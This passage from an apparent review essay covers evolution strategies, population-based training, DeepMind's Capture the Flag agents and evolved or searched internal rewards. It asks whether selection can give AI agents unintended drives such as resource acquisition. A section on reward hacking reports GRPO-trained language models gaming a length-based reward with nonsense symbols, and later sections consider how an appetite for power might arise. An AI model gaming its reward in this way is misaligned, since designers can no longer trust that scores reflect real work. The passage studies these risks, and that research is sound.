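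This departure from the gradient makes ES more like biological evolution. Lehman and colleagues note that high mutation rates can also push ordinary evolutionary algorithms towards robust solutions, provided that the best individuals are not copied unmutated into the next generation. A lineage that mutates heavily does best where mutations do little damage, even if peak fitness there is lower. ES differs from these algorithms in that robustness is part of its objective rather than a side effect.

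The σ at which this starts to matter depends on the size of the network. The typical length of a perturbation is about σ√d, where d is the number of parameters, so the same σ reaches much further in a larger network. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, proved that for a very broad class of scoring functions the ES update approaches the plain gradient as d grows, if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. If σ shrinks at that rate, the effect of the landscape's curvature cancels out, but the update can still depend on how the curvature changes from place to place. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit. These results describe the limit of large d, so they don't determine how a particular model with a particular σ will behave.

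### Thirty variants for billions of parameters

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that ES can handle large language models, the networks behind chatbots, with only 30 variants per step. Researchers had assumed for years that it could not, because these models have billions of parameters. The team fine-tuned seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which means they trained finished models further on a narrower task. In this task, called Countdown, the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

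They compared ES with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. ES outperformed both on every model, raising accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. They used the same settings for every ES run but tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model.

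Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, then ran the same ES code against a different implementation of GRPO. They tested two small models on four tasks, and GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, most of them by about four points or less. Both teams tested the same two models on Countdown, with these accuracies:

| Model | Source | ES | GRPO |
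|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The two teams' GRPO figures differ far more than their ES figures do. Much of the advantage that Qiu and colleagues reported for ES probably came from a weak run of GRPO, although the teams' set-ups may have differed in other ways too. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) later also found the methods close in *DART-ES*. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, plain ES averaged 72.07% across five models and GRPO averaged 73.26%. Their own version of ES, which takes problem difficulty into account, averaged 73.53%.

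Sarkar and colleagues went in the other direction and made the population enormous. Most of a network's parameters sit in large matrices, and a full perturbation of a matrix with m rows and n columns takes mn random numbers. Their method, EGGROLL, multiplies two thin matrices instead:

E = ABᵀ/√r

A has m rows and r columns, B has n rows and r columns, and r can be as small as 1. With r at 1, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs only 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. All the variants can also share the main matrix multiplication, each adding only a small correction, which makes training up to a hundred times faster. The restriction does little harm because the average of many such perturbations is not restricted in this way. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate under a local approximation that the simplest version adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance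 at this matrix size.

With this method Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch using up to 1,048,576 variants per step. It predicted text slightly better than a similar-sized model trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step, but training it took about 180 times as much processor time. They also fine-tuned models from the RWKV family, whose design leaves more memory free for testing variants. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% using GRPO on the same hardware for the same time, and a 7-billion-parameter model did better on GSM8K than with GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, but GRPO needed too much memory for a comparison. The two methods performed about equally well on transformers, the more common design.

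### Drift and forgetting

Surprisingly, 30 variants are enough. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) split each ES step into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. On a landscape with a constant slope, the part along the gradient has length α on average, and the perpendicular part has length of about α√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of variants. With 7 billion parameters and 30 variants, θ moves about 15,000 times as far perpendicular to the gradient as along it.

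Biologists would call the sideways part drift, the random change that is strongest in small populations. It need not hurt performance on the training task if only a few directions matter to that task, and Qiu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation as a possible reason for their result. But a direction that doesn't affect performance on Countdown may affect the model's other abilities.

That would fit the results of Abdi and colleagues, who tested the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense, while training it on Countdown. The ES model had almost stopped improving at Countdown after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag score kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best. The GRPO model's score stayed stable. After 500 steps, ES had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. GRPO had left about 95%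 of the parameters almost unchanged, whereas ES had changed most of them. The test covers only one model and one skill it already had, and the team used a population of only 30 variants. The formula suggests that a larger population would drift less.

### Better parents from worse offspring

Dailey and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, comparing the 30 variants at each step with the unperturbed parent model. Early on, many variants scored higher than the parent. Partway through training, almost none did, yet the parent kept improving for hundreds of steps. The same thing happened in a network of only 60,000 parameters that learned to read digits.

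A made-up example shows how this can work. Suppose that any perturbation of the usual length lowers the score by 5 points, because it disturbs a well-tuned network, and that the slope then adds or subtracts 1 point depending on the direction. Two opposite variants score 4 and 6 points below the parent, and the difference between them shows which direction is better. A step a tenth as long in that direction gains only 0.1 points from the slope, but the damage falls with the square of the distance, to 0.05 points, so the parent improves by 0.05 points. The proportions are realistic, since at the team's settings an ES step is about a tenth as long as a perturbation.

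The team tested parts of this explanation. Perturbations that did relatively well at full size tended to do so when shrunk, too. Smaller perturbations produced more variants that beat the parent, but training made less progress because noise hid the differences between variants. When the team used only the best of the 30 perturbations at each step, shrunk to the normal step length, the model improved but did clearly worse than with the full average. Averaging helps because the sideways parts of different perturbations partly cancel.

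The clearest practical difference between ES and a process with lineages is that a lineage has to continue from one of the mutated offspring and inherit whatever damage the mutation did, while ES takes a short step from the centre of the cloud of variants. A genetic algorithm with elitism would keep the same champion if every mutant were worse, so it has to use smaller mutations. In the humanoid experiments of Lehman and colleagues, the genetic algorithm needed a σ about nine times smaller than that of ES.

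### Reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward when it scores highly in a way its designers did not intend. Qiu and colleagues compared reward hacking under ES and GRPO by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer concisely. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a model could score well with short nonsense.

Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned this trick and produced a few meaningless symbols instead of words. This happened when the team applied little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, and stopped when they raised the penalty. The team used no such penalty with ES and saw no hacking in those runs, although the rewards were similar. The ES-trained models' answers also stayed closer to the original model's. This contrasts with the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues observed, but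 they used a different task and a different measure.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because ES rewards the average score of a distribution of parameters. A trick that works only at one exact point scores badly on average, because most of the variants around it fail. They have not tested this explanation directly, and their comparison covers one task, one model and four runs per setting. Even if they are right, ES would protect only against fragile tricks. It would not filter out a behavior that survives small changes to the parameters, whether or not the designers wanted it. A general tendency to gather resources could be such a behavior if the score rewarded it.

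## Population-based training: copying the better networks during training

Population-based training (PBT) has the lineages that evolution strategies lack, but gradient descent still does most of the learning. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as a way to choose hyperparameters. Researchers had usually tried settings one after another, which takes many full training runs, or trained many networks in parallel, which uses much of the computation on settings that turn out badly. Both approaches usually produced one fixed setting, although the best learning rate late in training may be very different from the best one at the start.

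### The algorithm

1. Train. Each network starts with its own random parameters, or weights, and its own hyperparameters, and learns by gradient descent.
2. Evaluate. After a set amount of training, the program scores the network on the measure the designers care about. This can differ from the loss. In the team's translation experiment, the program ranked networks by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that gradient descent usually can't optimise directly.
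3. Exploit. If the network ranks in the bottom 20%, the program overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a random member of the top 20%.
4. Explore. The program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and leaves the copied weights alone. Training then resumes.

Population-based training has no fixed generations. Each network checks a shared record of scores whenever it has trained long enough, so with enough machines a whole run takes about as long as training one network.

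A made-up example with five networks shows two rounds of this process. One fifth of the population is a single network, so in each round the worst becomes a copy of the best.

| Network | Learning rate, round 1 | Score | Learning rate, round 2 | Score | Learning rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 12 | 0.0001 | 17 | 0.00192 (copy of E) |
| B | 0.0003 | 20 | 0.0003 | 30 | 0.0003 |
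| C | 0.001 | 31 | 0.001 | 44 | 0.001 |
| D | 0.003 | 38 | 0.003 | 47 | 0.003 |
| E | 0.01 | 5 | 0.0024 (copy of D) | 52 | 0.0024 |

E's high learning rate wrecks its training in round 1, so E receives D's weights and 0.8 times D's learning rate. D and E start round 2 with identical weights, and E finishes five points ahead. The lower rate may have suited that stage of training, or E may have been lucky. PBT copies E either way, this time over A, and again happens to multiply the rate by 0.8. After two rounds, three of the five networks descend from the original D, and the learning rate in A's lineage has fallen from 0.003 to 0.0024 to 0.00192, a schedule nobody set in advance.

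### The results of 2017

Jaderberg and colleagues tried PBT on games, translation and image generation:

| Task | Population | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 three-dimensional levels | 40 | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Atari, four games | 80 | 147% of human score | 181% |
| StarCraft II, six mini-games | 30 | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English to German translation (BLEU) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
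| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The game experiments compared population-based training with random search, which used the same number of networks with random fixed settings and no copying. The translation and image experiments compared it with carefully tuned schedules, so their small gains are more impressive than they look.

PBT needed a fairly large population to beat random search. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, it scored slightly lower than random search with 10 networks (5,509 points against 5,635) but much higher with 80 (9,001 against 6,506).

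The team also tested the method with parts switched off, using 20 networks on four DeepMind Lab levels. Full PBT beat random search on all four levels, compared with two when only weights were copied and one when only hyperparameters were copied. Most of the benefit came from copying both together.

### Inheriting what a parent learned

PBT meets Lewontin's conditions. The networks differ, copies resemble the networks they came from, and high scorers leave more copies. But a copy also inherits everything its parent has learned and continues training from there, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength that came from hammering. Biologists call inheriting traits acquired during life Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals evolved this way.

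Mutation is also unusual, because the program deliberately varies only the hyperparameters. A new learning rate changes how a network will respond to further training but leaves its current behaviour the same. Behaviour varies because the networks started from different random weights and had different luck during learning. If one agent stumbles on a good strategy while exploring a game, PBT soon spreads it.

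That luck can matter a good deal. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, gave 32 agents identical hyperparameters and never changed them, so copying could spread only differences in weights. On two simulated running tasks, PBT still did better than 32 independent agents.

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) models PBT mathematically. In the model, a network with fitness F is copied at a rate proportional to e^F, and only its hyperparameters mutate. Ignoring mutation, this is the replicator dynamics with W = e^F. If learning is very fast compared with selection, the weights settle into a distribution that depends only on the hyperparameters. The Lamarckian inheritance of learned weights then has no effect, and the hyperparameters evolve by ordinary selection and mutation. Actual PBT runs are some way from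 that limit. Near it, copying hyperparameters alone would work about as well as full PBT, but in the DeepMind Lab test it did worse on every level.

In the dispute over evolved drives, Zador and LeCun's claim that AI systems never passed through natural selection is not quite right for networks trained with PBT, at least if selection by a designer's score counts as natural selection. But this selection mostly acts on dispositions that gradient learning has already produced. As with evolution strategies, it would favour hoarding only if hoarding raised the score, and gradient learning would usually reinforce hoarding in that case anyway. PBT could have more effect of its own where the hyperparameters include the agent's internal rewards, as they did for DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents. It could also have more effect where a network can influence its later scores, a possibility that researchers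 have tested using PBT.

### How strong is the selection?

The copying rule itself gives a rough measure of how much selection does in one round. Jaderberg and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it is short. Pick a random slot in a population of N networks and ask which network occupied it before copying, then which one supplied its contents afterwards. Beforehand, each network has probability p = 1/N. Afterwards, on average, each network in the top 20% has probability q = 2/N, each in the middle 60% still has 1/N, and each in the bottom 20% has none. The standard measure of the change is the relative entropy, the sum of q·log₂(q/p) over all the networks. The middle group contributes nothing, because log₂ 1 = 0, and neither does the bottom group, because q is zero. That leaves

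0.2N × (2/N) × log₂ 2 = 0.4 bits

For comparison, filling all the slots in a population of 32 with copies of one network would be a change of 5 bits. The true figure for PBT is slightly higher than 0.4 bits because the program picks donors at random, so some supply several copies and others supply none. In a large population this brings the average to about 0.47 bits, but the increase comes from chance rather than merit.

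Gradient descent makes many updates between rounds of selection. In the image experiment, rounds were 5,000 training steps apart. Each step updated a network that judged images five times and a network that generated them once, so there were 30,000 updates, each adjusting a whole network at once, for every 0.4 bits of selection.

Dividing one number by the other would be a mistake, because nobody has measured how many useful bits a gradient update contributes, and many updates are noisy or repeat earlier ones. A choice worth less than a bit can also have large effects, such as replacing a network whose training has collapsed or setting the learning rate for the next 30,000 updates. One lineage can also take over the population quickly. Suppose that one network in a population of 40 has an advantage that always puts it and its descendants at the top. The lineage grows on average from 1 network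 to 2, 4 and then 8, which fill the top 20%. It then gains 8 more each round, so it makes up the whole population after about seven rounds.

In the two family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues published, one for image generation and one for Atari, every final network descended from a single starting network. That alone doesn't prove that network's lineage was better, since random drift eventually has the same result. In both cases, rival lineages survived for a long time before dying out.

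The small figure therefore limits what selection can build much more than what it can choose. A few rounds of copying could not assemble a complicated strategy for gathering resources from nothing, but they could determine which of several strategies built by gradient descent the final network has.

### Greed for short-term gains

Computer scientists call a method greedy if it always takes the step that looks best at the moment. PBT is greedy because it ranks networks by their current scores, regardless of how well they will do later.

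*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) showed how much this can hurt performance. Lowering the learning rate usually improves a network's score immediately, but good hand-written schedules keep it high for much of training. Under PBT, the networks that lower it early win the next comparison and replace the rest. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, PBT with 50 networks found schedules that gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. Natural selection has a similar limitation, since it can't preserve a variant because of benefits that its descendants might gain much later.

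Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. The program ranks one group by current score, as before. To rank a network in any other group, it copies the network's weights to a spare worker, trains them with the best hyperparameters from the next group along, and measures how quickly the score rises. If the spare worker does convincingly better than the network that supplied those hyperparameters, that network copies the spare worker's weights. Weights thus pass from group to group, and the hyperparameters used to train them along the way form a schedule. FIRE PBT reached 76.5% on ImageNet with the same number of workers. The method assumes that faster improvement now predicts a better final result, at least between networks with similar scores and settings.

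Doulazmi and colleagues consider that assumption quite strong, and let some networks train for longer before judging them. They first showed that ordinary PBT does worse relative to random search as training goes on. On five simulated robot tasks, with selection every million steps, PBT roughly matched or beat random search on four after 50 million steps, but was behind on four after a billion. On the humanoid running task, some populations got stuck on gaits such as running on one leg, which are hard to improve without first doing much worse.

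They traced the trouble to learning rates that fell too early, as on ImageNet, and to repeated copying that left the population too uniform. The uniformity was harmful by itself, since on some tasks PBT fell behind independent agents even when the hyperparameters never changed. Their version of PBT has four groups of eight agents, with selection every 1 million steps in the fastest group and every 10, 25 and 50 million in the others. A poor performer in a fast group can receive both weights and hyperparameters from a slower group, but one in a slower group can receive only weights from a faster group, so that hastily lowered learning rates don't spread. This version had the best average score on all five tasks after a billion steps.

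*To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) compared five variants of population-based training and found no overall winner. Variants that chose new hyperparameters with a statistical model tended to be greedier than those that changed them randomly, which helped on tasks where short-term gains led to long-term ones and hurt on others. In *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025), the same researchers then proposed a version that restarts with longer gaps between rounds whenever progress stalls. It matched or beat five earlier variants on average across eight tasks. It was also competitive with other tuning methods such as ASHA, which stops weak runs early but doesn't copy better ones.

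### Where PBT is used now

PBT was still regularly used for reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026, especially in robotics. NVIDIA includes a version in its robot-training software. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), eight workers took about 16 hours to learn to move an object into a chosen position and orientation with a simulated robot hand. In *ADEPT*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) used PBT to tune the first stage of training for two robot arms with many-jointed hands. That stage amounted to 57 and 228 years of simulated practice. Later stages, which the team describes without PBT, adapted the skills to jobs such as fitting pegs into holes, and the final networks controlled real robots. Ray, a widely used software library, also includes a ready-made version of PBT.

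Language models are a different story. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, write that PBT has seen little use in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a capable assistant or agent. At Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, they trained eight copies of a model in parallel, using reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. Their version did better on average than eight independent runs on all four benchmarks, two of them tests of reasoning and two of using software tools. On Enigmata, a set of logic puzzles, the average accuracy late in training was:

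| Starting hyperparameters | Independent runs | PBT without mutation | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | 75.4% | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| Deliberately poor | 40.9% | 70.1% | 76.4% |

Copying alone prevented most of the damage from poor settings, and mutation repaired most of the rest. When the settings were well tuned, PBT mainly improved the weaker members of the population. The best independent model scored 78.0% and the best PBT model 78.1%, so a laboratory that already had good settings and needed only one model would have gained almost nothing from PBT on this test.

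Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of comparing networks. Some settings make each training step require much more computing, and networks run at different speeds. Comparing each network's latest version therefore favours those that have used more computing over those that have used it well. To correct this, the team compared networks at equal amounts of running time. The example shows how a score can favour heavy use of computing without anyone intending it, although no network here was seizing computing power.

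PBT never really took hold in language-model training. One reason may be that a population of eight needs eight times the hardware of a single run. There is little evidence that another method has displaced it there. A possible successor is a language-model agent that reads experimental results and decides what to change next. Xu and colleagues let such an agent make the copying and mutation decisions in their own system, and found the results fragile and highly sensitive to the agent and its instructions.

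## Capture the Flag agents: internal rewards shaped by selection

Most of the hyperparameters that PBT tunes affect how well a network learns, but in 2018 several of the same DeepMind researchers also used it to tune internal rewards, which affect what the network learns to pursue. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in Science in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. They let PBT adjust how much each agent valued events such as picking up a flag. Among famous AI systems, these "For The Win" agents come closest to having an evolved drive.

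### Two objectives

Two teams of two players compete for five minutes on a randomly generated map. To score, a player picks up the opponents' flag by touching it, carries it back to base and touches its own team's flag, which must be in place. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag it holds and returns to its base after a delay. The agents saw only the screen's pixels, and each learned separately.

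Each agent learned by reinforcement to maximise its own internal reward:

J_inner(π_p | w_p) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · w_p(ρ_p,t) ]

Here π_p is the policy of agent p, the rule by which it chooses actions, and ρ_p,t is the game event that the scoreboard registers for that agent at step t. The list w_p holds the agent's own weights, one for each kind of event. The factor γ, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count for less, and E averages over maps, teammates and opponents. The agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, with its own weights setting the reward for each event.

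Selection among agents served a different objective:

J_outer(w_p, φ_p | π) = P(the team of agent p wins)

φ_p stands for the agent's other hyperparameters and π for the whole population. The probability refers to the policy that agent p arrives at by learning with those weights and settings. A list of weights is therefore good if agents that learn from it win matches, however much or little internal reward they collect.

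PBT optimized the outer objective using 30 agents. It used the results of training matches to estimate how a team of copies of one agent would do against a team of copies of another. If the estimate showed that one agent was clearly worse, that agent copied the better one's network, reward weights and other hyperparameters. Most of the copied values then each had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.

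An agent can earn more internal reward than its opponent and still lose. In a hypothetical match, agent A's weights give 5 for picking up the flag and 1 for capturing it, while agent B's give 1 and 6. A picks up the flag nine times and captures it once, for an internal reward of 46. B picks it up four times and captures it three times, for 22. If their teammates score nothing, B's team wins by three captures to one, so PBT would favour B.

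### What the agents came to value

The designers chose 13 kinds of event and decided whether each was good or bad. The baseline agents used Quake's own points instead:

| Event | Sign of the internal reward | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| A teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
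| The agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| The agent returns its own team's flag | + | 1 |
| A teammate picks up or returns a flag (two events) | + | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag (two events) | − | 0 |
| Opponents capture, pick up or return a flag (three events) | − | 0 |

The agents' starting reward weights had random sizes between 0.1 and 10. Mutation only scaled a weight up or down, so it could never turn a penalty into a reward.

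The preprint traces three of the 13 weights through training. Early on, the agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Selection later lowered that weight, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled relative to the others. One plausible reason is that a beginner has to discover that flags matter, whereas a skilled player needs to complete captures and prevent the other side's.

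Mutation could produce changes of this size, though slowly. Training lasted about 450,000 games, and an agent had to play 1,000 games after copying another before it could copy again. A lineage could therefore undergo at most about 450 rounds of mutation, or roughly 22 changes per weight on average, and four increases are enough to double a weight. PBT may also have produced much of the change by spreading starting values that happened to work well.

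### How much the evolved rewards helped

Agents rewarded only for the result of the match learned nothing. The discount factor helps explain why. The agents acted 15 times a second, so with γ at 0.99 a reward one minute away counts for roughly one eight-thousandth of an immediate one. The result of a five-minute match therefore provides almost no learning signal for most of the play that led to it.

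Agents that learned from Quake's points improved but levelled off below strong human players, whom the For The Win agents clearly surpassed. That gap overstates the value of evolved rewards, because the For The Win agents also had a population to train with and a more elaborate network, in which one part updated faster than the other. A side test separates these ingredients. Jaderberg and colleagues took agents trained on Capture the Flag and had pairs of them fetch flags with no opponents present:

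| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| One agent playing itself, Quake points | 9 |
| Population, Quake points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards, two-speed network | 37 |

Replacing Quake's points with evolved rewards raised the total from 14 to 23. This is decent evidence that the evolved weights mattered, but it comes from a simplified game. The Quake points are also a weak baseline. The paper describes them as hand-tuned, but they are the game's default scoring system, which was not designed for training neural networks. A stricter test would train new agents with the final evolved weights from the start.

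In a tournament with 40 experienced players, a pair of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. The agents reacted faster and hit 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for the humans, but they still won more often than humans when the researchers lowered their accuracy to a human level. Two professional games testers then tried to find a weakness. After six hours they could win consistently on one complicated map by learning the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice.

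### Camping and home defence

The team sorted two-second clips of play into 32 kinds of behaviour. Early in training, the agents discovered one of these, "opponent base camping", in which an agent waits in the other team's base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became common midway, then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base came back towards the end, as the internal penalty for opposing captures grew.

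Camping and home defence are both acquisitive behaviour in the broad sense, since an agent occupies ground or holds on to something. The simplest explanation is that the agents learned these behaviours because their weights reward picking up a flag and penalise an opposing capture. Camping is also a short-term means to a reward, since waiting brings none in itself but puts the agent next to a flag that soon will.

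There is less reason to call either of them a drive, because a drive would have to persist even when flags no longer helped the agent win or earned it reward. The fetching test comes closest to checking this, but flags still counted in it. Camping depended on the network's design as well as on evolved rewards, since agents with evolved rewards but a simpler network did not camp.

### Why the best reward may pay for useless things

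It may seem odd that selection for winning should lead an agent to want anything other than a win. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had given a general answer nine years earlier. They defined the optimal reward for an agent as the one that produces the highest expected fitness:

r* = argmax_r E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the whole history of an agent's life as it learns from reward r in a randomly drawn environment, F is the fitness of that history, and argmax selects the r with the highest average fitness. Under this definition, r need not resemble F.

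In their main experiment an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried all 3,240 rewards that they could build from coarse settings for hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
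|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so most of its rewards came from the top row, which penalizes thirst directly. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone had such a penalty. The best penalty was 0.04. When the penalty was too large, agents drank enough but ate too little.

A second experiment produced a reward closer to a drive. The agent could open boxes, but food appeared in them only in the second half of its life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes, so the agent spent 10,000 steps opening them with no gain in fitness and was ready when the food appeared.

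Given unlimited time, the learning method in these experiments would have found the best behaviour from a reward for eating and nothing else. The extra rewards helped because the agents' lives were short. Similarly, a Capture the Flag agent that can barely take account of events a minute away needs an internal reward for capturing flags, because it cannot work out that captures lead to wins. Evolved rewards seem to partly substitute for foresight. If so, selection should favour them most in short-sighted learners, while an agent that plans well could pursue the same things as a means to its final goal.

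The word "evolutionary" describes the For The Win agents, which had real lineages, more literally than it describes the rewards found by Singh and colleagues. They tried every candidate reward, and none left descendants.

### Goals that agents inherit

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman built agents with inherited goals. Each agent in their simulated world had two small neural networks. The action network chose the agent's movements and could learn. The evaluation network, which stayed fixed for life, turned what the agent sensed into a number for how good its situation was. If that number rose after an action, learning made the action more likely, and if it fell, less likely. Agents with enough energy reproduced, and their offspring inherited mutated versions of both networks' starting weights.

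This went further than Capture the Flag, because nobody decided which sights should count as good or bad, and fitness meant only surviving and reproducing. An agent could be born with an evaluation network that approved of carnivores, and would then learn to approach them, which would probably soon get it killed. The task was still easy for evolution in one respect. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced. In their more abstract worlds without such clear signals, agents still sometimes evolved useful evaluations, which tended to distort the facts in ways that improved behaviour.

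Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, but they gave few settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each type, stopping at 2,000 steps:

| Agents | Average survival of the population, in steps |
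|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Learning accounts for most of the advantage. Inheritance added only about 60 steps, and evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules added about 200 steps, so the form of the policy mattered more than selection did. But evolution had little time to work in 2,000 steps, and the original study's most interesting effects appeared in runs of more than three million.

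In one of those effects, known as shielding, agents that had evolved good inborn behaviour no longer depended on good inborn goals, so selection stopped weeding out bad goals. An observer would see sensible behaviour and could easily misjudge what the agents' evaluation networks rewarded.

Competition is another reason evolved goals go out of date. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) argue in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that evolution slowly brings reward into line with fitness, but when agents evolve together, each one's improvement changes what is fit for the others. No single reward then stays best. That may be part of why the Capture the Flag weights were still changing late in training, when every agent faced much better opponents than it had at the start.

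### Learned and searched rewards since

Gradients can also produce a reward that nobody wrote. The method in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) keeps the two levels but uses gradients for both. One gradient updates the agent to increase the task's reward plus an internal reward, and the other updates the internal reward to improve performance on the task. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) extended the idea to rewards learned over many agent lifetimes. Neither method requires a population in which better members replace worse ones.

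Researchers have used this approach to learn more than rewards. Metoyer (2026) reports in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* that Oh and colleagues used a population of agents in many environments to discover a learning rule that surpassed existing ones on Atari games. Other groups have had language models write reward functions as code and improved those functions by evolutionary search.

Metoyer's own experiment tests what happens when an agent with a searched-for reward meets something new. The agents lived in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes, and had four "innate drives": to see new views, to pick things up, to put them down, and to work doors or boxes. Each drive k has a need, h_k, that starts at 0.5. The matching event lowers the need, which may then grow back. The internal reward at each step is the fall in the weighted sum of squared needs:

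r_t = V(h_t) − V(h_t+1), where V(h) = Σ_k w_k · h_k²

One search used CMA-ES, a relative of the evolution strategies that also adapts the shape of its cloud of variants, to look for the weights, and the rates at which needs fell and grew back, that best helped agents learn two training tasks. Under the reward it selected, an agent receives 0.16 for its first pickup of an episode, 0.24 for the first time it puts something down, and 0.10 for its first door or box. Further ones earn nothing because those three needs never grow back. The search could have selected a reward in which the need to pick things up grew back, so that later pickups were rewarded too.

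The selected reward also helped on a task not used in the search. Agents with this reward succeeded 46% of the time, averaged over training, compared with 0.4% for agents that had only the task's reward. A hand-designed reward that focused on the key and the locked door did better, at 77%.

Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the training tasks with an extra action that set all the needs to zero without penalty. Average success fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that agents achieved in a separate run without any internal reward. Taking the extra action gives the agent the whole remaining reward at once. Pickups and doors then give no reward for the rest of the episode, so the reward no longer guides the agent to the key. The search could not reject rewards with this weakness because the action did not exist while it ran. The test covers only one task and one selected reward. A hand-designed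 reward failed in a similar way in Metoyer's earlier work, so the search did not create the problem, but it did not remove it either.

### Wants that nobody wrote

Zador and LeCun argued that machines can serve whatever goals people give them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the usual contrast behind that view, in which engineers supply the reward in AI and evolution supplies it in animals. The For The Win agents fall between these two cases. Selection, rather than anyone at DeepMind, determined how heavily an opposing capture counted against an agent. It increased that penalty, and the agents then learned from the changed reward.

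This weakens the strongest form of the objection, since selection evidently can give an artificial agent wants that its designers did not specify. It is much weaker evidence that those wants will include power. The designers wrote the list of events, decided which were good and which were bad, and chose winning as the final test, so selection could change only how much each event counted relative to the others. Every match also began afresh, so an agent had nothing to accumulate for longer than five minutes.

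This method could be expected to produce a general appetite for resources only if two conditions changed. First, the space of possible rewards would have to be able to express such an appetite, which a list of 13 flag events could not do, although the evaluation networks of 1991 perhaps could. Second, the appetite would have to raise the score, as it might in a long game where holdings carry over from one round to the next. Researchers have since evolved internal rewards in games where agents can exhaust a shared resource, which tests greed more directly. Where both conditions hold, gradient methods that learn rewards could produce the same appetite, so an agent's lack of evolutionary ancestors would be little protection against it.

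## The AlphaStar league: exploiters and frozen opponents

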